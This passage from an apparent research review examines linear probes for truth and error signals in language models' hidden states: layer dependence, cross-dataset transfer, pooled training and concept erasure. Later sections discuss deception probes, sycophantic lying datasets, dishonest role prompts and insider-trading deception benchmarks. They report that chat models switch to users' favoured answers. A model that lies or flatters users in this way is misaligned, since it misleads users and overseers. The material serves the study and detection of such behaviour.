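The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. In-domain probes became almost perfect in the early to middle layers on F0 to F3. The signals for arithmetic and longer counts emerged in much later layers. F3 looks like a counting task but behaves like F2, probably because the model can simply check both cities.

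The F0 probe was almost perfect on its own task from layer 4. But its AUROC on the negated statements of F1 was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, and it transferred well only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation associated with truth lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7, about 38% lay along $t_P$ and 10% along $t_G$. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the share for $t_G$ was larger. These figures fit the formula above, which predicts reversal while $t_P$ is larger, chance performance when the two are equal, and transfer once $t_G$ is larger.

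Bürger and colleagues also did their analysis at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. This narrows Bürger and colleagues' claim but supports their explanation of the reversal.

The same measurements suggest caution in comparing models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from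 the model rather than the probing method.

However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12 or 13, close to the point where the two directions are equally strong, so small differences between topics could push a probe's AUROC above or below 0.5. A weaker model might make the same transition a few layers later. Testing every layer of each model would show whether capability affects how consistent the signal becomes, or only how early it becomes consistent.

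Layer depth can't fully explain negation failures either. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and the last layer of a 60-layer model, and their probes still failed. Their model was older and their sentences were more varied than the city sentences, so the failure has several possible causes.

The arithmetic signal emerges late in the network, which may be another reason why Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred better from TriviaQA to Math than in the other direction. Each source probe used the layer that worked best for the target. If the best layer for TriviaQA came earlier than the best one for Math, the Math probe would have had to learn from hidden states in which the arithmetic signal was still weak. A TriviaQA probe at a later layer would not have this problem, because the factual signal persists. Comparing the two directions of transfer at several fixed layers would test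 this explanation.

### Adding steps of reasoning

At layer 25 of the same Llama model, the F0 probe transferred well to negated and joined facts but much less well to F4 and F5. The A1 probe also lost accuracy on A2, and lost more on A3. Training on the harder A2 data didn't solve the problem, as the resulting probe had an AUROC below 0.65 on A3.

Part of this loss comes from the harder task itself rather than from transfer. If true and false statements barely separate in that task, no linear probe can do well on it, whatever its training data. Poulis and colleagues found that the hidden states for correct and incorrect equations overlapped heavily in A2 and A3.

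The comparison between F3 and F4 avoids this problem better than any other. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 scored 0.82, so the hidden states for F4 contained a usable signal that the F3 probe missed. Both tasks use the same sentence pattern and draw on the same knowledge. The main difference is that the model has to keep count in F4 but can take a shortcut in F3. When Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list, in-domain performance fell once the list had three cities and hardly fell further with four or five. This suggests that the drop comes from counting rather than length. However, longer lists also make longer sentences, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length on their results as a whole.

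This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the good transfer that Zhang and colleagues found between GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. Their models had already written out their reasoning, while a model reading an F4 statement has to count the cities without writing anything down.

The number of steps also seems to matter more than whether a task involves facts or arithmetic. With no instruction in the prompt, the A1 probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2, even though it was trained only on equations such as 37 + 15 = 52. The A2 probe transferred weakly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues saw a similar pattern in error detection, where TriviaQA probes worked on simple sums but failed on GSM8K. The transfer between facts and simple arithmetic in both cases suggests that recall and arithmetic do not have entirely separate correctness signals.

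Bao and colleagues tested a different added step, joining two statements with "and" or "or". In Llama 3.1 8B, they trained probes on single statements, both affirmed and negated, and tested them on the joined pairs. All the probes did better than chance, but on three of the six topics they did noticeably better on "and" pairs than on "or" pairs. An "or" statement can be true even when one part is false, so a probe that mainly detected a false part would make more mistakes on "or" pairs. The researchers themselves suggest only that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret.

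Difficulty in these experiments means the number of operations needed to check a statement. Ying and colleagues varied something different when they compared five types of truth, such as definitional and empirical truth. In studies of error detectors, difficulty usually means instead how rarely the model gets a question right, but Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the models could answer the counting questions or do the sums.

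### Asking the model to judge

In most experiments on statement truth, the model only reads a sentence. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They then took probes trained on the bare statements and tested them on the same tasks with the question added.

The effect of changing the prompt depended on the task. Probes for F0 and F1 lost a lot of accuracy at particular layers, and those for F3 to F5 lost a lot throughout. Arithmetic probes also got worse, but none collapsed. Their largest drop was for A1 at layer 12, where even the in-domain AUROC was only about 0.65. So changing the prompt can damage a probe about as much as changing the dataset, even when the statements and their truth values stay the same.

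Probe directions learned with and without the question also had low cosine similarity, and for F0 to F2 they were almost perpendicular. Cosine can be misleading, so the loss of accuracy is better evidence. Still, directions learned with differently worded instructions to assess the statement had very high cosine similarity, so asking for a judgement mattered more than the exact wording of the request.

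The researchers ran several controls to find out which part of the prompt was responsible:

- Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made almost no difference.
- Keeping the question but removing "Answer" produced directions close to those for bare statements.
- Replacing the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." changed the directions less than the real question did, even though "Answer:" was still there.

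The full effect therefore needs both a request to judge the statement and a cue to answer. The model is then about to output a verdict, so its hidden state probably contains information about the next word, and a probe could simply detect that word.

This would also explain why the question improved some transfer. With an instruction to judge, the average AUROC of the A1 probe on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the A2 probe, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. If the model is about to give the same kind of verdict about a sum and a city, a probe that detects the verdict will work on both. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' actual answers, so it is unclear whether a probe adds anything beyond the answer or its probability. The improvement also varied between model families. In the Gemma models, mainly the F3 to F5 probes transferred better to F0 to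 F2.

The question didn't help with the harder targets, F3, F4 and F5, where transfer remained low with every prompt. The limit on counting appeared in all four models.

Adding context to a prompt can have a different effect from adding an instruction to judge. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without added context in four models and four datasets. The directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers but converged in the middle ones, so the conclusion again depends on the layer. Context generally increased the separation between true and false statements.

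The wording of the statement itself can matter too. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the statements instead of adding reasoning steps or instructions, and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Poulis and colleagues point out that both teams found truth probes to be more fragile than earlier researchers had assumed, despite using very different designs. If corrupted wording alone can weaken the separation between true and false statements, some of the loss between benchmarks may come from differences in how the questions are written rather than in what they test.

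### From written statements to the model's own answers

In these experiments, using an early layer, adding a counting step or changing the prompt can each lower AUROC even when the topic and underlying facts stay the same. This weakens the common inference that a low AUROC on a new dataset means the new task uses a different skill.

It is less certain how much of this applies to generated answers. Marks and Tegmark excluded question answering from their definition of truth and chose statements about facts the models had very likely learned. Error detectors are most useful where the model hasn't learned the answer, and Vicidomini's results suggest that the signal is weaker there. A logistic regression on Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden states scored 0.989 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce, and 0.854 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts. The model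 correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts. The lower score is consistent with a weaker signal for unfamiliar facts, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

A probe that relies on association may also work poorly on the model's own mistakes, which tend to be plausible. A probe that has learned to detect matching names could rate a made-up answer highly for the same reason the model gave it.

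Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on question answering. They used 20 of the model's own sampled answers to each TriviaQA question, as well as correct and incorrect options from MMLU. They report that the probes generalised effectively and were well enough calibrated on some tasks to help select which answers to keep. Poulis and colleagues describe the same results as weaker than those for negation and joined statements, and suggest the number of reasoning steps as a reason. That may apply to some MMLU questions, but many trivia questions require only one fact. For those questions, less familiar facts and more plausible mistakes seem at least as likely to explain the weaker results.

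A more direct test would turn the same graded series of tasks into questions. The model would say how many of the listed cities are in Germany, instead of judging the statement "Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany", and a probe would predict whether its answer was right. Testing probes at every layer, with and without written reasoning, would show whether the reversals and the counting limit also occur in error detection.

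## Training one detector on many datasets

Training on many datasets at once might isolate a general signal of correctness, as CH-Wang and colleagues suggested, because features peculiar to each dataset could cancel out. The two main attempts since then reached opposite conclusions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained on 41 datasets and concluded that a general direction for correctness may well exist. Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets at a time and concluded that models have many directions for correctness, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

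### Joint training on 41 datasets

Liu and colleagues first trained a logistic regression probe on one dataset, TruthfulQA, using hidden states from Llama 2 7B Chat. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA raised that average to just 57%, so the probe's simplicity was not the main problem.

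They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. The training data came from 14 of these tasks (41 datasets), including reading comprehension, paraphrase detection, sentiment analysis and arithmetic. The test data came from the other three (eight datasets), which were short factual questions without a passage, summarisation, and sentence completion. The model read ready-made correct and incorrect answers instead of generating its own. The incorrect ones were either wrong options from the dataset or plausible errors that the researchers created, mostly with GPT-4.

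The probes used the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them. The researchers trained a small probe on each head, found the one or two heads that worked best for each training dataset, and joined those heads' outputs into one long vector. Probes that used ordinary hidden states instead were at least three points less accurate.

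They trained a logistic regression and a mean-difference probe on these vectors. The mean-difference probe's direction is the average vector for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones. They compared both probes with the probability of the answer, with the model's reply when asked whether the answer was correct, and with a fine-tuned copy of the model. The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets, in per cent.

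| Training data | Logistic regression | Mean difference | Output probability | Asking the model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 other tasks ("cross-task") | 69.2 | 70.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| Those, plus other datasets from the target's task ("cross-domain") | 71.4 | 69.5 | 62.6 | 66.1 | 76.1 |
| All of these, plus the target dataset ("in-domain") | 79.1 | 71.6 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 85.2 |

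The first row is a held-out-task test. Both probes did much better than the TruthfulQA probe and clearly better than the two baselines. The advantage over the baselines was larger in Mistral 7B, where the mean-difference probe reached 77.1% and the better baseline 64.3%. It was very small in Llama 2 13B Chat, where the probe reached 73.9% and asking the model gave 72.7%.

Adding other datasets from the same task (second row) raised the accuracy of logistic regression by only 2.1 points, while adding the target dataset itself raised it by another 7.7. Most of what the probe lacked was therefore specific to the dataset rather than the task. This fits poorly with the idea that each skill has its own signal, since other datasets from the same task should then have helped a lot. The comparison is less clear for factual questions, because the 14 training tasks already included Natural Questions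 and TriviaQA with their short answers rewritten as full sentences. For those two datasets, the cross-task test is also easier than a test on an entirely new task would be.

Much of the gain from adding the target dataset to the training data comes from summarisation. On XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries, a logistic regression probe was 64% accurate after training on other tasks and 66% after training on another summarisation dataset as well. Adding XSum to the training data raised its accuracy to 90%. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries, while the correct ones came with the dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style rather than errors.

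GPT-4 also wrote false answers for several of the training datasets, so the same shortcut could inflate the cross-task results, but it can't explain most of the transfer. After cross-task training, the mean-difference probe averaged 69.4% on the four test datasets whose false answers came from GPT-4 and 71.5% on the four that came with their own wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. Accuracy generally rose as they increased the number of tasks from one to 14. The number of examples per dataset mattered much less, and ten (410 in total) gave about the same accuracy as 800. However, 410 labelled answers may not be enough, because choosing the attention heads used another 100 or so from each dataset. The results still suggest that someone who can label only a fixed number of answers should spread them over many datasets.

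### Held-out tests on seven datasets

Azizian and colleagues used the seven datasets from their transfer matrix and had the models generate their own answers. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the other six. On the held-out dataset, this probe's AUROC was always substantially lower than that of a probe trained on that dataset.

They then tested whether the target's direction could be built out of the other six. They restricted the probe to

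$$\theta_\alpha=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\theta_i$$

where $\theta_1$ to $\theta_6$ are the directions of the probes for the other datasets, and used labelled answers from the target to choose the six multipliers $\alpha_i$. Even with this help, the restricted probe did worse than the target's own. The researchers take this as direct evidence that the directions are orthogonal.

The result shows that the target has useful information outside the space spanned by the other six directions, but not that the six have nothing in common with the target. If each dataset had one signal shared with the others and one of its own, the restricted probe could recover the shared signal but would still do worse than an unrestricted probe, because it would miss the target's own signal. Comparing the restricted probe with guessing is a better test for a shared signal.

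A more flexible probe didn't help either. Azizian and colleagues built a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with a gating layer that sets how much each one contributes for a given hidden state. When they trained it on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, it did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six, even when they used labels from the seventh to choose settings such as the learning rate. But this kind of flexibility seems unlikely to help with transfer anyway. The gating layer can learn that one network suits trivia and another suits maths, but it has no training examples from which to learn which networks suit a new task.

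Finally, Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets together. It nearly matched the seven separate probes on their own datasets, and so did a probe made by adding up the seven probes' weight vectors. They argue that if the vectors' directions overlapped much, adding them would cause destructive interference, so the success of the sum confirms that the directions are nearly orthogonal.

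### Why success on pooled tasks doesn't prove a shared signal

One direction can work on several tasks that have nothing in common, so the near-success of the seven-dataset probe, which used a single direction for every task, does not necessarily contradict Azizian and colleagues' conclusion. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. Answers to task A vary only in the first number, answers to task B only in the second, and answers to task C only in the third. We train a probe on A and B together and get the weights (1, 1, 0).

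| Task | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The probe is perfect on A and B but useless on C, where it scores every answer 0. Its weights, (1, 1, 0), are the sum of the weights of the separate probes for A and B, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Adding C to the training data would give the weights (1, 1, 1), which are perfect on all three tasks even though the tasks share no signal. A hidden state with thousands of dimensions can easily hold seven or even 41 separate signals.

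Now suppose the hidden state has a fourth number, which is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones in every task. A probe using only this number would also be perfect on A and B, so the pooled results would be the same. The two cases differ only on C, so tests on held-out tasks provide evidence about a shared signal, while results on pooled tasks do not.

The interference argument has a similar weakness. If all seven probes had the same direction, their sum would have it too and would work as well as each one alone. Probes interfere only when their directions conflict. For example, a probe for B with weights (−2, 1, 0) is perfect on B, because answers to B never vary in the first number, but adding it to A's probe gives (−1, 1, 0), which ranks the answers to A backwards. The success of the sum therefore suggests that the seven probes don't seriously conflict, which could be true whether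 they use separate signals or a shared one.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. Azizian and colleagues compare the held-out probe with one trained on the target, while Liu and colleagues compare it mainly with guessing and with the baselines. Liu and colleagues' logistic regression also failed by the first standard, because it was 9.8 points less accurate when its training data excluded the target. Azizian and colleagues' held-out probes had some success by the second standard. At their default thresholds, they accepted 52% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones on average, which would be 59% accuracy if half of the answers were correct.

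This is still well below the 70% that Liu and colleagues found, and the choice of metric probably doesn't explain the gap. Accuracy depends on a threshold as well as a ranking, so measuring accuracy should have made Liu and colleagues' probes look worse. But it may have exaggerated the probes' advantage over output probability, because the cross-task threshold for that baseline came from a different dataset, and typical probabilities vary a lot with the length and style of the answers. When the threshold and the example answers in the prompt mostly came from the target dataset, the baseline's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.5%.

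The number of datasets could explain much more. Suppose each dataset's probe combines a shared signal of length 1 with a specific signal of length 2, and the specific signals are perpendicular to one another. If we add up $n$ such probes, the shared part has length $n$ but the specific parts together have a length of only $2\sqrt n$, because they point in different directions. The cosine between the sum and the shared signal is then

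$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2+4n}}$$

This is 0.45 for one dataset, 0.77 for six and 0.95 for 41. The calculation should be a reasonable guide to joint training, which gave results close to those of a simple sum. Six datasets might therefore be too few to isolate a signal that 41 would reveal, especially when three of the six can be similar general-knowledge datasets. But features shared by many of the training datasets would not cancel, even if they had nothing to do with correctness.

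Training on more datasets could also help simply by making it more likely that one of them resembles the target. This could explain Kadavath and colleagues' result, because their mixture included arithmetic and the target was GSM8K. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, adding datasets closely related to the target helped logistic regression only slightly and made the mean-difference probe a little worse. That suggests resemblance is not the main reason for the gain, but the 41 datasets already included some related to the target. A cleaner test would remove the training datasets most similar to each target and check whether accuracy still rises as more of the remaining ones are used.

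The other major difference is the source of the answers. Liu and colleagues' probes classified text that the model had only read, while Azizian and colleagues' probes classified the model's own output. Lee and colleagues' small pilot on TruthfulQA suggests that this can matter a lot, since a direction calculated from ready-made answers did no better than guessing on generated ones. Seventy per cent accuracy on ready-made answers is therefore not a reliable estimate of how well a jointly trained probe would detect a model's own mistakes.

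### Mixtures of generated answers

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested dataset mixtures on generated answers in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In the main comparisons, they varied the source of the training answers but kept their number at 1,800. Their metric, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the lowest-scoring ones are discarded. It is 1 for the best possible discarding order and 0 for a random one.

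The table shows the average for three datasets with short answers: SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, which contains conversations made up of questions and answers about a passage. The probe is a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. It reads the middle layer and averages over all the tokens in the answer.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The target dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 |
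| Nine other datasets, including question answering and summarisation | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| One dataset of medical questions | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| None (output probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The probe trained on the nine-dataset mixture was the best transferred probe in both models. Its advantage could come from the variety of the data or from datasets similar to the target, such as TriviaQA when the target was SciQ. The three summarisation datasets are a better test of a shared signal because they contain no question answering. Probes trained on them still did clearly better than chance on short questions, and better than probes trained on medical questions, which nominally belong to the same task as the targets. This fits poorly with the idea that signals group by task.

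However, the output-probability baseline (the probability of the whole answer) beat every probe in the table except the Llama probe trained on the target dataset. Stacey and colleagues also compared eleven existing methods. Only one of them beat the baseline on short answers after training on other datasets, by 0.59 to 0.57 in Llama. Their own new method reached 0.61 in the same test. Both methods combine a trained detector with the output probability. As in the ten-dataset experiment, there was little reason to replace the output probability with a transferred probe.

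More data from the same sources helped little. Using four times as many training answers raised the mixture's score in Llama from 0.36 to 0.40, on a smaller set of tests that included one dataset with long answers. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the number of examples matters less than the number of datasets.

On three datasets with long answers, the mixture scored only 0.03 in Llama and 0.01 in Gemma, while probes trained on the target dataset scored 0.32 in both models. Some of this failure came from how the answers were marked. The main experiments used AlignScore, a small model that estimates whether an answer agrees with the reference. On PubmedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge for both training and testing. The mixture then scored 0.31 in Llama, and the probe trained on PubmedQA scored 0.69. A mixture can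 therefore score poorly because its labels measure correctness badly, even if the hidden states contain a signal that would transfer.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a larger mixture for a related problem, training probes to detect lies. The mixture has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Its labels mark statements the model knows to be false, so the paper doesn't test whether a mixture of that size would help detect honest mistakes. Ying and colleagues, who also study truth and lying, recommend making the training data as diverse as possible but warn that no mixture is guaranteed to cover a new domain.

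### Changing the model's computation

These probes all read the model's ordinary hidden states. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) instead changes the hidden states to make errors easier to detect, without altering the model's weights. It inserts a few extra vectors into the input, as if they were additional words, and trains them together with a linear probe. This usually improves detection on familiar datasets. In Qwen3 8B, it raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.762 to 0.856.

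Training a detector on multiple datasets did not make transfer reliable. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets and tested them on the third.

| Held-out dataset | Linear probe | With learned prompt vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

The learned vectors helped on TriviaQA but apparently hurt on GSM8K, and most of the scores are close to chance. Two training datasets may be too few. The three datasets also differ in the skill they test and in format (short answers, written reasoning and multiple choice), so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure.

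Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) also fine-tuned the model itself in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They graded about 20,000 generated answers from 16 datasets and compared three detectors on MMLU, a 57-subject exam benchmark that was not among the 16. The first detector was a small neural network that read the last layer of the unchanged model. The second added LoRA, a set of small trainable matrices that change how the model computes its hidden states. The third also used LoRA but asked the model in words whether the answer was correct. The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and their chat versions.

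On multiple-choice questions, the probe on the unchanged model beat the baselines. When the model had to write its own answer to the same questions, good performance required fine-tuning. The probe failed to transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, while the fine-tuned detector with the worded question transferred well, and even did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on them. Training on about 1,000 graded answers gave most of the benefit of training on 20,000.

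Kapoor and colleagues' comparison may be somewhat unfair to probes, because they read only the last layer. In Stacey and colleagues' tests on short answers in Llama, the nine-dataset mixture scored 0.26 with the last layer and 0.46 with the middle one. But Liu and colleagues, who chose their features carefully, also found that fine-tuning did better in the cross-task test, by about seven points. When they trained on only one task, fine-tuning did worse than their probes. Fine-tuning seems to need varied data more than a linear probe does, presumably because a more flexible detector can fit one dataset's quirks more closely.

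Kapoor and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned detector on 62 easy programming problems, although its training data contained no code. AUROC was 0.80 for Llama 2 7B, 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.70 for Mistral 7B Instruct, compared with 0.57, 0.66 and 0.47 when the researchers asked the unmodified models whether their answers were right. These scores are high for a task so different from the training data, but the test was very small. Llama 2 7B solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%), so its AUROC depends on how the detector ranked those two programs against the 60 incorrect ones.

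Fine-tuning may create the shared signal that a detector relies on, so good transfer afterwards doesn't show that the original hidden states contained one. But one of Liu and colleagues' results suggests that fine-tuning at least strengthens a signal that was already there. They applied the logistic regression trained on the original Llama 2 7B Chat, unchanged, to the hidden activations of their fine-tuned copy, and cross-task accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2%. Fine-tuning had made correct and incorrect answers easier to separate along a direction the logistic regression had already found.

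A detector might also transfer by recognising hard questions. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original labels, so that the detector could learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. This detector did about as well as the probe on the unchanged model, and much worse than the detector trained on the real answers. A classifier that read general-purpose text embeddings also roughly matched the probe. The probe may therefore have relied in large part on the difficulty of the question, while the fine-tuned detector also used the answer.

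A detector built on one model can also make that assessment of another model's answers. Fine-tuned Mistral 7B often predicted Llama 2 7B's mistakes better than Llama 2 7B did. Such a detector may be checking the answer against its own knowledge of the subject. If so, its success on a new task would depend on its knowledge of that task as well as on any general signal of error.

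## Whether a shared correctness signal exists beneath the specific ones

Poor transfer shows that training on one dataset didn't find a shared signal, but such a signal may still exist. Ying and colleagues therefore propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that hidden states contain some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some in several domains, and some in only one. If they are right, a probe trained on a single dataset learns a mixture of these directions and transfers badly when the narrow ones dominate.

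Almost any pattern of transfer fits this hypothesis, so transfer scores alone can't test it. It is harder to determine whether the general directions reflect one signal that all the domains share or several specific signals added together.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (what happens in a well-known story) and ethical. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds. It made the false ones by altering true ones, such as by adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing dataset in which the assistant judges whether an action is wrong.

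The researchers also built two datasets of lies, one sycophantic and one expectation-inverted. For the sycophantic dataset, they asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest reply to the same biography and question, but with the user favouring the model's original answer. The expectation-inverted dataset places Azaria and Mitchell's sentences after the prompt telling the model to play a dishonest person, so the true sentences count as lies.

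Every probe had an in-domain AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two datasets of lies. Probes trained on the lies also transferred poorly. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and the expectation-inverted probe ranked ordinary statements backwards. But a single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

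The strong transfer among the five kinds of truth may be slightly overstated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the probe's settings to maximise it. Four of the five kinds also share a method of construction, in which adding "not" to true statements makes the word more common among the false ones. If a probe relied partly on this cue, some of its transfer between those four kinds would reflect wording rather than truth. Making statements false in varied ways reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

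The labels for expectation-inverted statements are reversed, so a probe that detected literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on them. The probes trained on ordinary statements scored near 0.5 instead, which means the instruction to be dishonest must have changed the hidden states enough to nearly cancel the signal these probes use.

The direction found by training on all the domains ranks true statements above false ones in ordinary prompts and below them after the dishonesty prompt, so it can't simply represent factual truth. It could represent something like whether a statement fits what the prompt calls for. An error detector based on that could miss a model's honest mistakes, which may fit the prompt just as well as correct answers do. Alternatively, the direction may combine one signal for ordinary statements with another for the dishonest role, as in the earlier three-axis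 example.

A single probe may also detect less than specialised ones. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC for deception by only 0.032 with one universal probe, but by 0.108 when they matched a probe to each type of deception. They picked the matches after seeing the results, so 0.108 is closer to an upper bound than to the gain a user could expect.

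### Why sycophancy stands apart

Ying and colleagues suspected that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant, had made models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, so they compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59.

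How well a probe transfers between the same two tasks can therefore depend on the model's training. The researchers suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison shows only a correlation. The result is also less robust in the Qwen models they tested, where the gap appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports much better transfer. In three models with two to eight billion parameters, a logistic regression trained on sycophancy prompts had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on true and false statements. In a fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 0.61. Pandey argues that Ying and colleagues' probes overfitted to features specific to each dataset, and that a direction calculated from average hidden states would capture only the signal the datasets share. But Pandey got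 the scores of 0.83 to 0.85 with ordinary logistic regression on whole hidden states, so they don't test this explanation.

The probes in the two experiments also had different tasks. Pandey's had to detect whether the user's stated belief was wrong, while Ying and colleagues' had to detect whether the model had abandoned its own answer. A user's false belief is itself a false statement, so the transfer of Pandey's probe to other false statements is much less surprising. The choice of layer also had a large effect, as it did in Poulis and colleagues' tests of negation. In Gemma-2-2B, the AUROC was 0.83 at layer 22 but 0.67 at layer 14.

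Pandey also found that in each of twelve models, 40% to 87% of the attention heads that responded most to sycophancy prompts were also among those that responded most to false statements. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but left its accuracy at judging facts almost unchanged (69% before and 70% after). This is evidence of shared machinery, which a probe's AUROC can't provide. However, overlapping heads can still produce different directions. When the model agreed with a user on a matter of opinion, the direction they produced was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness.

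### Removing one direction at a time

To look for general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues used two methods that delete information from hidden states. The older one is iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe and scale its direction $w$ to length 1.
2. Subtract from every hidden state its component along that direction, $h'=h-(w^\top h)\,w$. The probe now gives every hidden state the same score.
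3. Train a new probe on the altered hidden states, and stop if it does no better than guessing.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones because the altered hidden states no longer vary along them. A single round rarely removes everything, since many directions can partly separate the same two groups. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, which cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy, so the method removes only information that a linear probe can detect.

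Ying and colleagues applied the method in stages, starting with probes trained on all the domains, including three existing benchmarks in which the model deceives someone in its own responses. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on the insider-trading benchmark. The next four directions were also accurate in every domain. The researchers then removed directions common to smaller groups of domains, and finally trained probes on each domain separately. Most of these last probes were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

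This last result is good evidence that some directions work on one dataset and not on others. These narrow directions needn't represent a special notion of truth, since a quirk of wording in one dataset would produce the same result. The researchers also had to erase many general directions before the narrow ones appeared. The paper's text implies that they erased 14, but its figures show 21 or 22.

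The five general directions are harder to interpret, because several directions can carry the same signal. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a hidden state contains the same information twice. The state is (1, 1) for a true statement and (−1, −1) for a false one, and the first probe uses only the first number. Removing that number leaves the second, and a new probe on it is just as accurate. This procedure finds two perpendicular directions but only one signal. In Jiang's experiments with small sequence models that tracked things like nested brackets rather than truth, probe accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of 60 runs after one direction was removed.

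Accuracy in every domain also does not show that the five directions are shared. If the model stored each domain's separate signal several times over, training on the pooled data could find one combination of these signals and, after that one was erased, find another. Each combination would be accurate in every domain even though it consisted of domain-specific signals.

### Removing whatever predicts one domain

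The second method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), deletes everything that linear classifiers can use in one step. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, exactly when the groups have the same average hidden state. The method therefore makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible:

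$$r(h)=h-W^{+}PW\,(h-\mu)$$

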